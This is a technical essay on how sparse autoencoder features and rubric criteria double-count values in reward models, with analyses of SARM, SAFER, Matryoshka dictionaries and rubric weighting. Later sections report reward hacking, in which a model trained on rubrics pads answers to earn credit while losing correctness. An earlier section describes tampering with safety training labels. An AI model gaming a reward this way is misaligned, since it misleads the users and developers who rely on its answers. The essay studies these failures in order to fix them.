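A dictionary's width limits its total number of features. The number that represent a particular value depends partly on how often that value appears in the dictionary's training text. In the toy model, the split reduces the average number of active features by p(A and B), so splitting a common combination reduces that average more than splitting a rare one.

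Suppose a combination of brackets and quotation marks makes up 1 per cent of the tokens in a set of web pages, and refusals to help with fraud make up 0.01 per cent. A separate feature for the brackets then reduces the training loss 100 times as much as one for the refusals. A dictionary trained on these pages might have dozens of features for punctuation and one for refusals, while a dictionary trained on conversations about safety might have dozens for refusals.

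The number of features per concept also depends on the sparsity setting and the type of autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues found that dictionaries with few active features at a time tend to learn precise features that miss many cases, while those with many active features tend to learn broad ones that also respond to the wrong cases. Covering all of safety would therefore take more features when few are active at a time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite a benchmark in which TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, split concepts more than the older type with an absolute-value penalty.

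Even with all these settings fixed, the features depend on the random seed, which determines the autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 on two separate measures. For Pythia 160M, a small research model, dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent.

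With nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings. The share of features that dictionaries had in common fell as the dictionaries got wider and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies found more than 90 per cent agreement, but with smaller dictionaries and the older type of autoencoder.

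The unmatched features may matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which reappear in other training runs carry most of the useful information. The others have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But as a group, they occupy much the same part of the model's internal activity in every run. This suggests that different runs often divide the same information in different ways. For example, one run might separate refusals by topic, into fraud and violence, and another by tone, into polite and blunt.

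In that example both runs have two features for refusal, so a low rate of matching features doesn't prove that the number of features per value varies. Neither study counted the features per value. A developer could train several dictionaries with different seeds and count the safety features in each.

Decision analysts may list more attributes for the objectives people care about, but dictionary training uses no information about people's preferences. Correct punctuation could easily have more features than refusing to help build a bomb, because punctuation is far more common in most text, even though the refusal may matter more to people.

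### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka dictionaries are designed to keep general features intact. Bussmann and colleagues trained them on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features. Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors at five nested sizes: the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and the whole dictionary. The features in each set therefore have to reconstruct the model's activity as well as they can without the features that come after them.

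If an early feature for refusals stopped activating on fraud, and a feature near the end of the dictionary covered those cases instead, the reconstruction from the first 2,048 features would get worse. Training therefore penalizes absorption, so the general feature tends to stay active alongside the narrow one.

The researchers saw this in dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the two names had their own features, and the general feature no longer responded to them. A Matryoshka dictionary of about 25,000 features also had narrow features for the names, but its general feature still responded to both.

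The table compares Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with otherwise similar ordinary ones, at an average of 40 active features per token.

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the model's activity explained | 72% | 70% |

On most measures, Matryoshka dictionaries held steady or improved as their width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while ordinary ones often got worse. Training a Matryoshka dictionary with five nested sizes took about 50 per cent longer than training an ordinary one.

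In a reward model, Matryoshka training would mainly replace features that each cover a separate part of a value with a parent feature and narrower children. Under a ridge penalty, this arrangement distorts the value's weight much less. But the evidence that Matryoshka training reduces splitting comes from features for the first letters of words, and the method may work less well for a value such as honesty, whose boundaries are less obvious.

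Matryoshka dictionaries also have more hedging, because their inner levels are in effect very narrow dictionaries. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues improved the balance between absorption and hedging by changing how much each level counts in training, but some of both remained. A general safety feature among the first 2,048 features might therefore cover every kind of refusal and still contain some of the signal for apologies.

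## Reward models built on dictionary features, and edits to them

SARM is the clearest example of a reward that adds up dictionary features, so it is a good place to look for an effect of splitting. Zhang and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, using the internal activity halfway through a Llama 3 model. They took the activity only at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features for the meaning of whole sentences instead of single words. They then removed the later layers, attached the encoder (the half that computes the feature activations) at the cut, and gave each feature a coefficient. They trained the coefficients and the remaining layers on about 80,000 pairs of answers, keeping the encoder fixed.

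SARM's dictionary has 16 times as many features as there are numbers in the model's activation vector. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once, according to *SARM*, the notes published with the model (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). SARM computes the reward from the last token of the answer alone, so two safety features add up only if both are active on that token.

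This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how often a reward model prefers the right answer, compared with 72.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell only to 68.4. A reward model can therefore score well without meaningful features or sensible weights on them.

### What SARM's coefficients suggest

The paper lists ten of SARM's coefficients, with absolute values from 0.000351 to 0.000885. Five of the coefficients belong to features for harmful content: offensive language, harmful advice, violence, instructions for illegal acts, and the risks of crime. If all five features had an activation of 1, they would lower the reward by 0.0037. The two features for calculations would raise it by 0.0012 at the same activation. The average absolute coefficient differs much less between the two groups (0.00074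 and 0.00058), so most of the difference in their effect on the reward comes from the number of features.

This fits the idea that a value's weight in the reward increases with the number of its active features. But ten examples that the researchers chose as illustrations are weak evidence about 65,536 coefficients. The conference version of Zhang and colleagues' paper also includes a diagram with values of 0.000011 to 0.000058 beside features for compliments, profanity and getting around restrictions. If these are coefficients, SARM's coefficients vary by a factor of at least 80, and the number of features matters less. If they are coefficients multiplied by activations, they aren't evidence either way.

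Why the coefficients are similar also matters. The earlier limit of about 0.0019 on how far training could move any of them assumes that the optimiser was Adam and that the coefficients started near zero. The paper doesn't name the optimiser or mention a penalty for this stage. The coefficients probably did start near zero, because the researchers also released a copy of the model from before reward training in which every coefficient is zero.

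SAFER, which shares several authors with SARM, describes the training of its own reward models in more detail. Shi and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks each coefficient slightly at every step, and lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which makes the average rate about half the peak. If SARM's training followed the same pattern, no coefficient could have moved much beyond 0.00094. Four of the ten printed coefficients are between 0.0008 and 0.0009, as we would expect if training stopped while they were still growing.

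Shrinkage would hardly have mattered. With SAFER's settings, each step removes at most 0.000002 per cent of a coefficient, and the whole run of about 800 steps removes less than 0.002 per cent. So if splitting changed the weights in SARM, the short run is a more likely cause than a penalty, and a short run would mainly have favoured values with copies.

Some SARM features are active on the same text. In the paper's lists of texts that activate each feature, a sentence about code that is easy to reuse appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". These features have coefficients of 0.000801 and 0.000763, so both increase the sentence's reward. They may measure two different merits of the sentence or count the same merit twice.

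The lists also show that one feature can mix several values. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" responds to advice against asking for sensitive information by email, but also to a polite closing line that invites further questions, so its coefficient partly rewards politeness.

### The edit to one safety feature

Zhang and colleagues present SARM's coefficients as controls that a developer can adjust. To test this, they scored every feature by how much more active it was on preferred answers to a set of safety questions than on rejected ones. They then multiplied the coefficient of the highest-scoring feature by a constant.

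They then compared rewards on RewardBench 2 before and after the edit. The target set contained the preferred answers to safety questions. The comparison set contained everything else, including the rejected answers to the same questions. Rewards clearly rose in the target set and stayed largely the same in the comparison set.

Because the reward is a sum, changing one feature's coefficient can only change the reward for answers where that feature is active. The flat result in the comparison set therefore shows that the feature is rarely or only weakly active there. This is useful to know because a feature for refusals could easily have been active on needless refusals of harmless requests too.

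The researchers didn't edit the other safety-related features or measure how much safety's total weight had changed. Many of SARM's safety-related features respond to harmful content and have negative coefficients, so raising a positive coefficient doesn't change the penalty for harmful advice. If two answers both help with a fraud and one gives more detail, neither may activate the edited feature, in which case the edit wouldn't change their scores.

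The edited feature also had the highest score out of tens of thousands, so it is likely to cover an unusually large part of safety. The same change to a typical safety feature would probably have moved fewer answers, or moved them less.

### The arithmetic of edits

The effect of an edit depends on how much of the value the edited feature carries. Suppose safety has a total weight W in some answer, and one feature supplies a share s of it. Multiplying that feature's coefficient by c gives

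new total weight = W(1 + (c − 1)s)

A lone feature has a share of 1, so doubling its coefficient doubles the weight of safety. One of four equal copies has a share of 0.25, so doubling its coefficient raises the weight of safety by 25 per cent. A developer would have to multiply that copy's coefficient by five to double the weight through it alone. One of four exclusive parts has a share of 1 in its own quarter of cases and 0 in the rest.

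In every case in the table, safety starts with a total weight of 2, either as one feature with a coefficient of 2, four copies with coefficients of 0.5 each, or four mutually exclusive parts with coefficients of 2 each. All activations are 0 or 1, and the four parts are equally common.

| Edit | One feature | Four copies | Four exclusive parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Double one coefficient | 4 | 2.5 | 4 in a quarter of cases, 2 in the rest |
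| Set one coefficient to zero | 0 | 1.5 | 0 in a quarter of cases, 2 in the rest |
| Add 0.5 to every safety coefficient | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Set every safety coefficient to 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Double every safety coefficient | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling one coefficient raises the average weight of safety by 25 per cent, whether the features are copies or exclusive parts. A developer who checks only the average reward can't tell the two cases apart, but they affect users very differently. The reward rises slightly for every safe answer if the features are copies, while with exclusive parts the weight might double for fraud and stay the same for bombs.

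Adding a fixed amount to the coefficient of every feature labelled "safety" is risky because the total increase depends on the number of features. Adding 0.5 to each coefficient raises safety's total weight by 0.5 if it has one feature, but by 2 if it has four copies of that feature. A developer who tuned the amount on a small dictionary and reused it on a larger one could therefore raise safety's weight by four times as much as intended. Doubling every safety coefficient avoids this problem, provided the developer has found all the safety features.

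The natural way to remove an unwanted reward, such as one for flattery, is to set its coefficient to zero. If flattery has four copies in the dictionary, zeroing one coefficient leaves three quarters of the reward in place. If flattery is instead split into features that each respond to a different kind, the edit removes the reward for one kind, perhaps praise for the user's writing, but still leaves the reward for praising the user's intelligence. Someone who tested only praise for writing would conclude that the edit had worked perfectly.

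When features are nested, the effect of an edit also depends on whether it changes the parent or the child. In the earlier ridge example, a parent feature for safety had a coefficient of 0.49 and a child feature for illegal acts had 0.10. Doubling the parent's coefficient raises the total weight from 0.59 to 1.08 in illegal cases and from 0.49 to 0.98 in other safety cases. Doubling the child's raises it only from 0.59 to 0.69, and only in illegal cases. A developer worried about crime might therefore edit only the "illegal acts" feature and get a smaller effect than they expected.

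An edit to one feature is hard to judge without knowing about the other features, as an experiment by Shi and colleagues shows. They multiplied the activation of one safety feature in an ordinary reward model by five while the model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 ordinary chat pairs. The preferred answers gained an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. If the later layers of the model respond proportionally, the feature contributed about 0.26 points to the safe answers before the edit.

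The measured gain is the same whether this was the only safety feature or one of four equal copies. If it was the only one, the edit made safety count five times as much. If it was one of four, the edit doubled safety's total contribution from 1.04 points to 2.08.

### How the choice of features favours copies

A developer who wants to edit a whole value has to find its features first, and common ways of searching treat copies and exclusive parts differently. SAFER gives each feature a score, which Zhang and colleagues also relied on to choose the feature they edited:

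s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is the feature's summed activation over the preferred answers, h⁻ is the same sum over the rejected answers, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. C stops a rarely active feature from getting a high score by chance.

Suppose C is 20, and a single safety feature has a summed activation of 90 on preferred answers and 10 on rejected ones. Its score is 80/120, or 0.67. Four copies of the feature would each get almost the same score. If the feature instead splits into four equal, mutually exclusive parts, each has summed activations of 22.5 and 2.5, and its score is 20/45, or 0.44. A developer who keeps only features with scores above 0.5 would keep all four copies and none of the parts.

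SAFER combines its 32 safety features without learning any coefficients. It adds the activations of features for safe behaviour, subtracts those for unsafe behaviour, and divides by the length of the answer. Every feature therefore has a coefficient of the same size, so if the features are equally active, a concern with three features counts three times as much as a concern with one.

Shi and colleagues used the result to choose which training pairs to tamper with. When they reversed the labels of the 5 per cent of pairs with the highest safety scores, the smaller reward model's accuracy on safety fell from 92.3 to 71.8 per cent, while its accuracy on chat rose slightly. The method therefore finds pairs that matter for safety. But if refusals of illegal requests have more features than privacy does, pairs about illegal requests would tend to score highest, and a developer using the score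 to audit the data could overlook privacy.

*SparseRM* selects features by how often they are active. For each feature, it subtracts the share of rejected answers that activate it from the share of preferred answers that do. It keeps the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones. A broad safety feature that is active on 40 per cent of preferred answers and 10 per cent of rejected ones has a difference of 0.30. If it were split into four equally common features that are never active together, each would have a difference of 0.075, and all four might go unselected. Four copies of the broad feature would each have a difference of 0.30 and would take up four of the 128 positive places.

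*SparseRM* also leaves the activations out of its reward and uses projections, which measure how far the model's internal activity points along each chosen feature's direction. Projections can make exclusive parts behave more like copies. Suppose two refusal features are never active together, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. When the internal activity lies along the first direction with a length of 1, the projections are 1 and 0.8, even though only the first feature is active. Splitting a value would then be more likely to raise its weight than to lower it.

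A small neural network converts the 256 projections into a reward, so no feature has a single coefficient. The researchers also train a separate model for each task, such as truthfulness or safety. Because no reward combines truthfulness and safety, the results can't show whether one gains weight at the other's expense.

The accuracy figures are of little help. With the selected directions, the model was right on 94.4 per cent of safety pairs, 90.2 per cent of pairs from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, and 93.6 per cent of truthfulness pairs. With random directions, accuracy was only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points lower.

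### Steering features with preference data

Dictionary features can also control a language model without a separate reward model. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that strengthens or weakens features inside a language model as it generates text. They used pairs of preferred and rejected answers as training data and kept the language model and the dictionary fixed.

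The add-on has a learned threshold for each feature and leaves the feature unchanged if the proposed change is below it. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. Splitting a feature should barely change this penalty, unlike an ordinary penalty on coefficients. Four copies can each change by a quarter as much, and four mutually exclusive parts each change by the full amount in a quarter of cases, so the average penalty is the same as for a single feature.

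To see what the add-on had learned, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features into groups by their descriptions. One group covered alignment concepts such as ethics, safety and honesty, and another covered style, such as punctuation and formatting. They then switched off the add-on's changes to one group at a time and measured how much the training loss rose.

| Gemma 2 model | Group | Features | Rise in loss | Rise per feature |
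|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Alignment | 11,143 | 0.05 | 0.0000045 |
| 2B | Style | 15,391 | 2.54 | 0.000165 |
| 9B | Alignment | 2,920 | 0.21 | 0.000072 |
| 9B | Style | 1,889 | 0.75 | 0.000397 |

The researchers emphasise the rise per feature, which was nearly 37 times as large for style as for alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as large in the bigger one. The rise for the whole group is a better measure of how much a value counts, and its ratio of style to alignment was about 51 in the smaller model and 3.6 in the bigger one. If the dictionary had split every alignment feature into ten copies with the same joint effect, the rise per alignment feature would have been a tenth as large, even though the model behaved the same way.

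Style comes out ahead by either measure, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the researchers' main conclusion that the add-on lowered the loss largely through presentation. The sorting could affect it, since it agreed only moderately with human judgement, but the researchers report that the result holds under pessimistic assumptions about sorting errors.

Switching off both groups in the 9B model raised the loss by 1.64, well above the 0.96 sum of their separate effects. This could happen if features in one group partly compensate when the other is switched off. Switching off one group alone would then understate how much the model relies on it, much as switching off one of several duplicate features would.

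Ferrao and colleagues also trained new add-ons that couldn't change the style features. In the 9B model, the loss was 2.62, compared with 2.46 for the normal add-on and 3.21 for the normal add-on with its style changes switched off. By changing other features, the retrained add-on avoided nearly four fifths of that increase in loss. In the 2B model, it avoided about half. If a developer edits a coefficient and then continues training, features outside the edited group may take over some of that group's effect.

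With the style features blocked, scores on a test of truthfulness rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the 2B model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the 9B model. But all these add-ons badly damaged the models' writing. The normal add-on cut the 9B model's win rate in a comparison of open-ended answers from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent, and blocking the style features raised it only to 5.6 per cent. The method is more useful for diagnosis than for building a better model, and the researchers present it that way.

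### Named dimensions and personal preferences

One way to avoid a long list of overlapping features is to merge similar reasons for a choice before learning any weights. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ask a language model for reasons to choose each option in a pair, such as two films or two chatbot answers. The model then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. These dimensions serve a similar purpose to sparse autoencoder features.

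People can edit the dimensions while the system is still learning their preferences. After each choice, the system displays an inference, for example that the person loves emotional films, and the person can remove it or change its strength. To decide which inferences to display, the system divides each dimension by its largest value, so a dimension doesn't appear first just because its values are larger. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model with a ridge penalty and a second penalty that pulls the coefficients towards the person's edits.

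In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these edits further improved predictions of choices that the system hadn't seen. Merging reasons in advance resembles how a careful analyst removes double counting, but the resulting dimensions miss most of the variation between options. They captured about 14 to 17 per cent of it for dilemmas, films and wines, and only 6 per cent for chatbot answers, where they would matter most for a reward model.

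Some dimensions may also still overlap, since the ridge penalty applies equally to each dimension and does not group them by value. If two of the fifteen dimensions were near copies, a person could lower the weight on one and see the weight on the other rise when the system refits the model, because their past choices would still favour the same total weight.

Wojtowicz and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which works from the bottom up by labelling features in existing datasets of human judgements. Such a method takes its features from the data, so the number of features for each value depends on how finely it divides them.

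*MoF* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a description of the user instead of the answer. The resulting features feed a router, which sets the weight of each of several shared preference models. The router is designed to ignore the current question so that it responds to the user's lasting preferences. Splitting could matter because several copies of a feature for "prefers caution" could influence the router more than one would. This would change the mix of preference models, and a developer couldn't detect it by adding up reward coefficients.

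### Dictionary width and the weight of a value

The most direct test of splitting would be to train the same reward model on dictionaries of different widths and measure each value's total weight at each width. Some of the studies described here vary the width, but they measure accuracy, and none reports a value's total weight at more than one width.

Zhang and colleagues tried five widths on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose internal activity has 3,072 numbers at each token.

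| Dictionary features | RewardBench 2, overall | RewardBench 2, safety |
|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 63.0 | 87.1 |
| 36,864 | 62.6 | 86.1 |
| 49,152 | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| 73,728 | 63.9 | 87.6 |
| 98,304 | 62.9 | 85.6 |

The safety score moves by less than three points and has no steady trend. This is reassuring about the quality of the model, but the weight of safety could change a lot without affecting these scores. Suppose a safe answer gains the full weight of safety over its rival but is 1 point behind on everything else. It wins whether that weight is 2 or 8. The change in weight affects the result only in closer conflicts. For example, a safe answer that is 3 points behind on everything else loses at a weight of 2 but wins at 8. If a benchmark has few such conflicts, its scores would hardly change.

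Shi and colleagues repeated their tampering experiment with dictionaries half and twice the usual size. After they reversed 5 per cent of the labels, accuracy on safety was 65.0 per cent with 8,192 features, 71.8 with 16,384 and 68.4 with 32,768. Again, accuracy shows no steady trend as the dictionary grows. The experiment also measures how well the features pick out training pairs rather than how much weight safety has in a reward.

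The counts from Ferrao and colleagues show that the number of features per value can differ a great deal between dictionaries. Style had more features than alignment in the 2B model's dictionary but fewer in the 9B model's. The language models also differ, so dictionary width alone may not explain the reversal.

A proper test could use SARM's design with little extra work. Researchers would train SARM at several widths, with several random seeds for each, on the same preference pairs and for the same number of steps. They would then collect pairs of answers that differ only in safety and pairs that differ only in style, and divide the average reward difference for the safety pairs by the average for the style pairs. This ratio cancels out the arbitrary scale of the rewards and doesn't require anyone to decide which features belong to safety. If it stayed the same while the number of safety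 features grew, splitting would have had no effect on how much safety counts relative to style.

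## Rubric rewards that count the same quality more than once

Rubric rewards make double counting easier to study than dictionary features do, because anyone can read the items and count them. A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as "gives the correct dose" or "warns about alcohol". A language model, the verifier, checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of the results. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write it as

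s = Σ wₖ vₖ

Here vₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Developers use such rewards to train models on tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice.

Rubric rewards also follow the additive value model from decision analysis. Unlike SARM's coefficients, their weights are directly comparable and aren't fitted. A person or a language model assigns them, or the developer weights every item equally. When weights are fitted, extra copies of a feature can only bring the quality's total weight closer to the one that best matches people's choices. Assigned weights have no such limit, so double counting could be worse in rubrics.

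Developers usually write a separate rubric for each prompt, so most of the items in a rubric apply to the same answer, and mutually exclusive items should be rare.

### One criterion split into four

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The rubric has three equally weighted criteria: the answer states the correct maximum dose, warns about overdose, and is easy to read. Answer A clearly states the correct dose but has no warning, so it scores 0.67. Answer B is a rambling list of overdose warnings that never mentions the dose, so it scores 0.33.

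The developer then replaces the warnings criterion with four: the answer mentions liver damage, tells the user to check other medicines for paracetamol, advises heavy drinkers to ask a doctor, and says to get help after an overdose. B meets all four.

| Rubric | Total weight of warnings | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three items, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Six items, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
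| Six items, with the four warnings sharing the old weight | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

B now wins, although neither answer has changed. Weighting every item equally has the same effect as a person giving every listed attribute an equal share. But the extra weight helps only answers that meet several of the new items. If B included only two of the four warnings, both answers would score 0.33.

### Repeated credit and pairwise weights

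In a similar example from Yang and colleagues, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria. In another of their examples, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. The criteria in that example don't overlap, but several minor ones together outweigh the important one.

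Their remedy resembles the Analytic Hierarchy Process. A language model compares the criteria two at a time and picks the one that matters more for the prompt. It judges each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, and a standard calculation finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them.

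The researchers tested the weights on six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. All methods used the same criteria and yes/no results, so any difference in accuracy comes from the weights.

| Test set | Equal weights | Model assigns all weights at once | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
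| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Pairwise comparisons raise accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights. The researchers chose some settings separately for each test set, which may overstate the method's accuracy, but accuracy barely changed across fixed multiples of 2 or more.

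The weights also mattered in training. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, had a length-corrected win rate of 16.7 per cent on a test of general instructions. Training raised this to 19.1 per cent with equally weighted rubrics and to 23.5 per cent with pairwise weights.

These results don't separate the effect of repeated credit from the effect of giving minor items too much weight. But repeated credit may be a substantial part of the problem. Another method in the study only lowers the weights of criteria whose results tend to go together, and it gained 0.9 to 2.7 points over equal weights.

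Pairwise comparisons don't necessarily remove repeated credit, though. Suppose the model rates the paracetamol dose above every other item and rates the others equally, and the fixed multiple is 3. With three items, the dose has a weight of 0.6 and the warning has 0.2, so A wins by 0.8 to 0.2. With six items, the dose has 0.375 and the four warnings have 0.125 each. The warnings now have half the total weight, so the two answers tie. To prevent this, the model would have to account for the overlap between the warnings by rating each one below readability.

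### Whether language models have a splitting bias

Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models give inconsistent numerical ratings and that, when they rate several qualities together, one rating can shift the others towards it. Language models may plausibly also give too much weight to a quality that a rubric lists several times, as people do. The study doesn't test this, because it compares ways of weighting a fixed list of criteria and never splits a criterion.

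The rating scale can produce a splitting bias even if the model has none. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask language models to give each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A single criterion about warnings can get at most 3, but four separate ones must total at least 4. A model that considers the warnings minor even when taken together cannot express this once the rubric lists them separately. A proper test would therefore let the model use any number, including fractions.

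### How often rubrics contain redundant criteria

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a guide to common faults in rubrics, defines criteria as redundant if two or more reward or penalise the same behaviour. The test is whether removing a criterion changes only how points are allocated, and not what the rubric checks. For example, an essay rubric that gives five points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "writing is easy to understand" has redundant criteria. Two criteria can be closely related without being redundant. A computer file has to be in a valid format before it can contain the required fields, but these are separate checks.

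Experts found redundant criteria in 26.3 per cent of human-written rubrics and 23.3 per cent of those written by language models. These percentages could come from as few as 5 of 19 and 7 of 30 rubrics, so they don't show that either kind is better. Annotators agreed about redundancy in 87 per cent of comparisons. A language model was less reliable at finding it, with an F1 score of 0.64. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) also includes redundancy as a category of fault in medical benchmarks.

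These figures count rubrics with at least one redundancy, so a rubric with one repeated item counts the same as a rubric with a dozen. In a later version of the guide, Qi and colleagues inserted reworded duplicates into 60 expert-written rubrics. Their automatic redundancy score rose for these rubrics but not for rubrics with other faults, and it didn't rise further when they duplicated more of the criteria. The amount of duplication strongly affects the weights. If half of a rubric's equally weighted criteria each have one duplicate, that half has two-thirds of the total weight.

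The frequency of redundant criteria also understates the effect of splitting. The four paracetamol warnings would not count as redundant, because removing the one about alcohol changes what the rubric checks, but they still double the weight of warnings. A developer could remove every redundant criterion from a rubric and still have this problem.

### Things to include and things to avoid

Many rubrics may split one quality into several items that don't repeat each other. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2 per cent of the weight. Items about things to avoid, including checks that the facts are correct, had 8.6 per cent. The imbalance was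 smaller in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, where items about things to include had 76.1 per cent and items about things to avoid had 22.5 per cent.

Rubrics probably have more items about completeness because things to include are easier to list than faults to avoid. A rubric for a question about a baby's fever can name a temperature, several symptoms, a medicine and a reason to call a doctor. But an answer can be misleading, long-winded or off the point in too many ways to list in advance, so the rubric's author might write a single item such as "avoids misleading claims". If the items have similar weights, completeness has several times the weight of honesty, even if the author cares about both equally.

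Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics. After training, its answers met 42.5 per cent of the items about things to include, up from 27.6 per cent, and 49.6 per cent of the items about things to avoid, down from 51.6 per cent. Under the rubrics' weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to a reward out of 100, and the second removes only 0.2. The model would have lost only 4.4 points if it had failed every item about things to avoid.

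Three strong language models then compared the answers. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The researchers caution that this evidence is correlational. The model met more of the items about things to include while its answers got longer and contained more false claims, but that doesn't prove the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Testing this would require changing the weights and training the model again. The researchers also trained only once for each combination of settings, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

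*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the incentive more directly, by editing answers to 300 medical questions before any training and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. A model can therefore gain far more reward by mentioning extra items than it loses by leaving out the most important advice.

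The researchers attribute the problem to adding up the scores, which lets easy items make up for a missed critical one. When they grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the trained model recovered about a third of what it had lost on a separate set of doctors' criteria. In their formula, a group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, so a longer group still counts for more. But its credit is also harder to earn, because meeting only the easy criteria earns nothing.

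### Giving more weight to things to avoid

An obvious response to the imbalance is to raise the weights of rubric items about things to avoid. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this as a comparison for their own method. They had a language model increase those weights, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the new rubrics, and used another language model to judge whether the trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

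| Training reward | Wins against the original model, medical test set | Wins, HealthBench | Average length in characters, medical test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Ryu and colleagues' method | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

Reweighting barely helped, possibly because the imbalance was so large. Items about things to include had a 90.2 per cent share and items about things to avoid had 8.6 per cent, so doubling the weight of the second group raises its share only to about 16 per cent. That group would need more than ten times its original weight to match the first. Reweighting also can't penalise a fault that no item covers. For example, the model can still pad its answer if no item rewards brevity.

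Ryu and colleagues' own method judges the whole answer. It divides the answer into sentences and measures precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. It then combines this with recall, which is the ordinary rubric score. In the simplest version, the reward is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.44. If padding raises recall to 0.5 but lowers precision to 0.25, the reward falls to 0.33. The model therefore loses points for unnecessary sentences even if no rubric item forbids them.

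The method corrects for repeated sentences but not for overlapping rubric items. To decide which sentences are necessary, it gives each rubric item one unit of credit and divides this among the sentences that address the item. Four sentences that all give the same warning get a quarter of a unit each. But a sentence also gets credit for every item it addresses, so a single warning that matches four overlapping items gets four units. Overlapping items also count separately in recall.

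### When repetition shows that something matters

Fu and colleagues argue that some repetition is useful. They have a language model write a rubric from five points of view: a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. For each role, the model writes a few criteria and gives each one a weight. They then combine the lists and delete only word-for-word duplicates. They keep similar criteria because they think a quality that appears independently under several roles is probably important.

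This reasoning is sound if the authors are independent. Suppose each author has an 80 per cent chance of listing an important criterion and a 30 per cent chance of listing a minor one. If one author lists a criterion, the odds that it is important are 2.7 times higher than before. If five independent authors all list it, the odds are about 135 times higher. But if the other four copied the first, the odds are still only 2.7 times higher.

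The five roles are somewhere in between. They have different instructions but use the same language model, which may mention alcohol five times because it has the same tendency in every role. Even independent agreement only shows that a criterion is likely to be important, not that it should have five times the weight.

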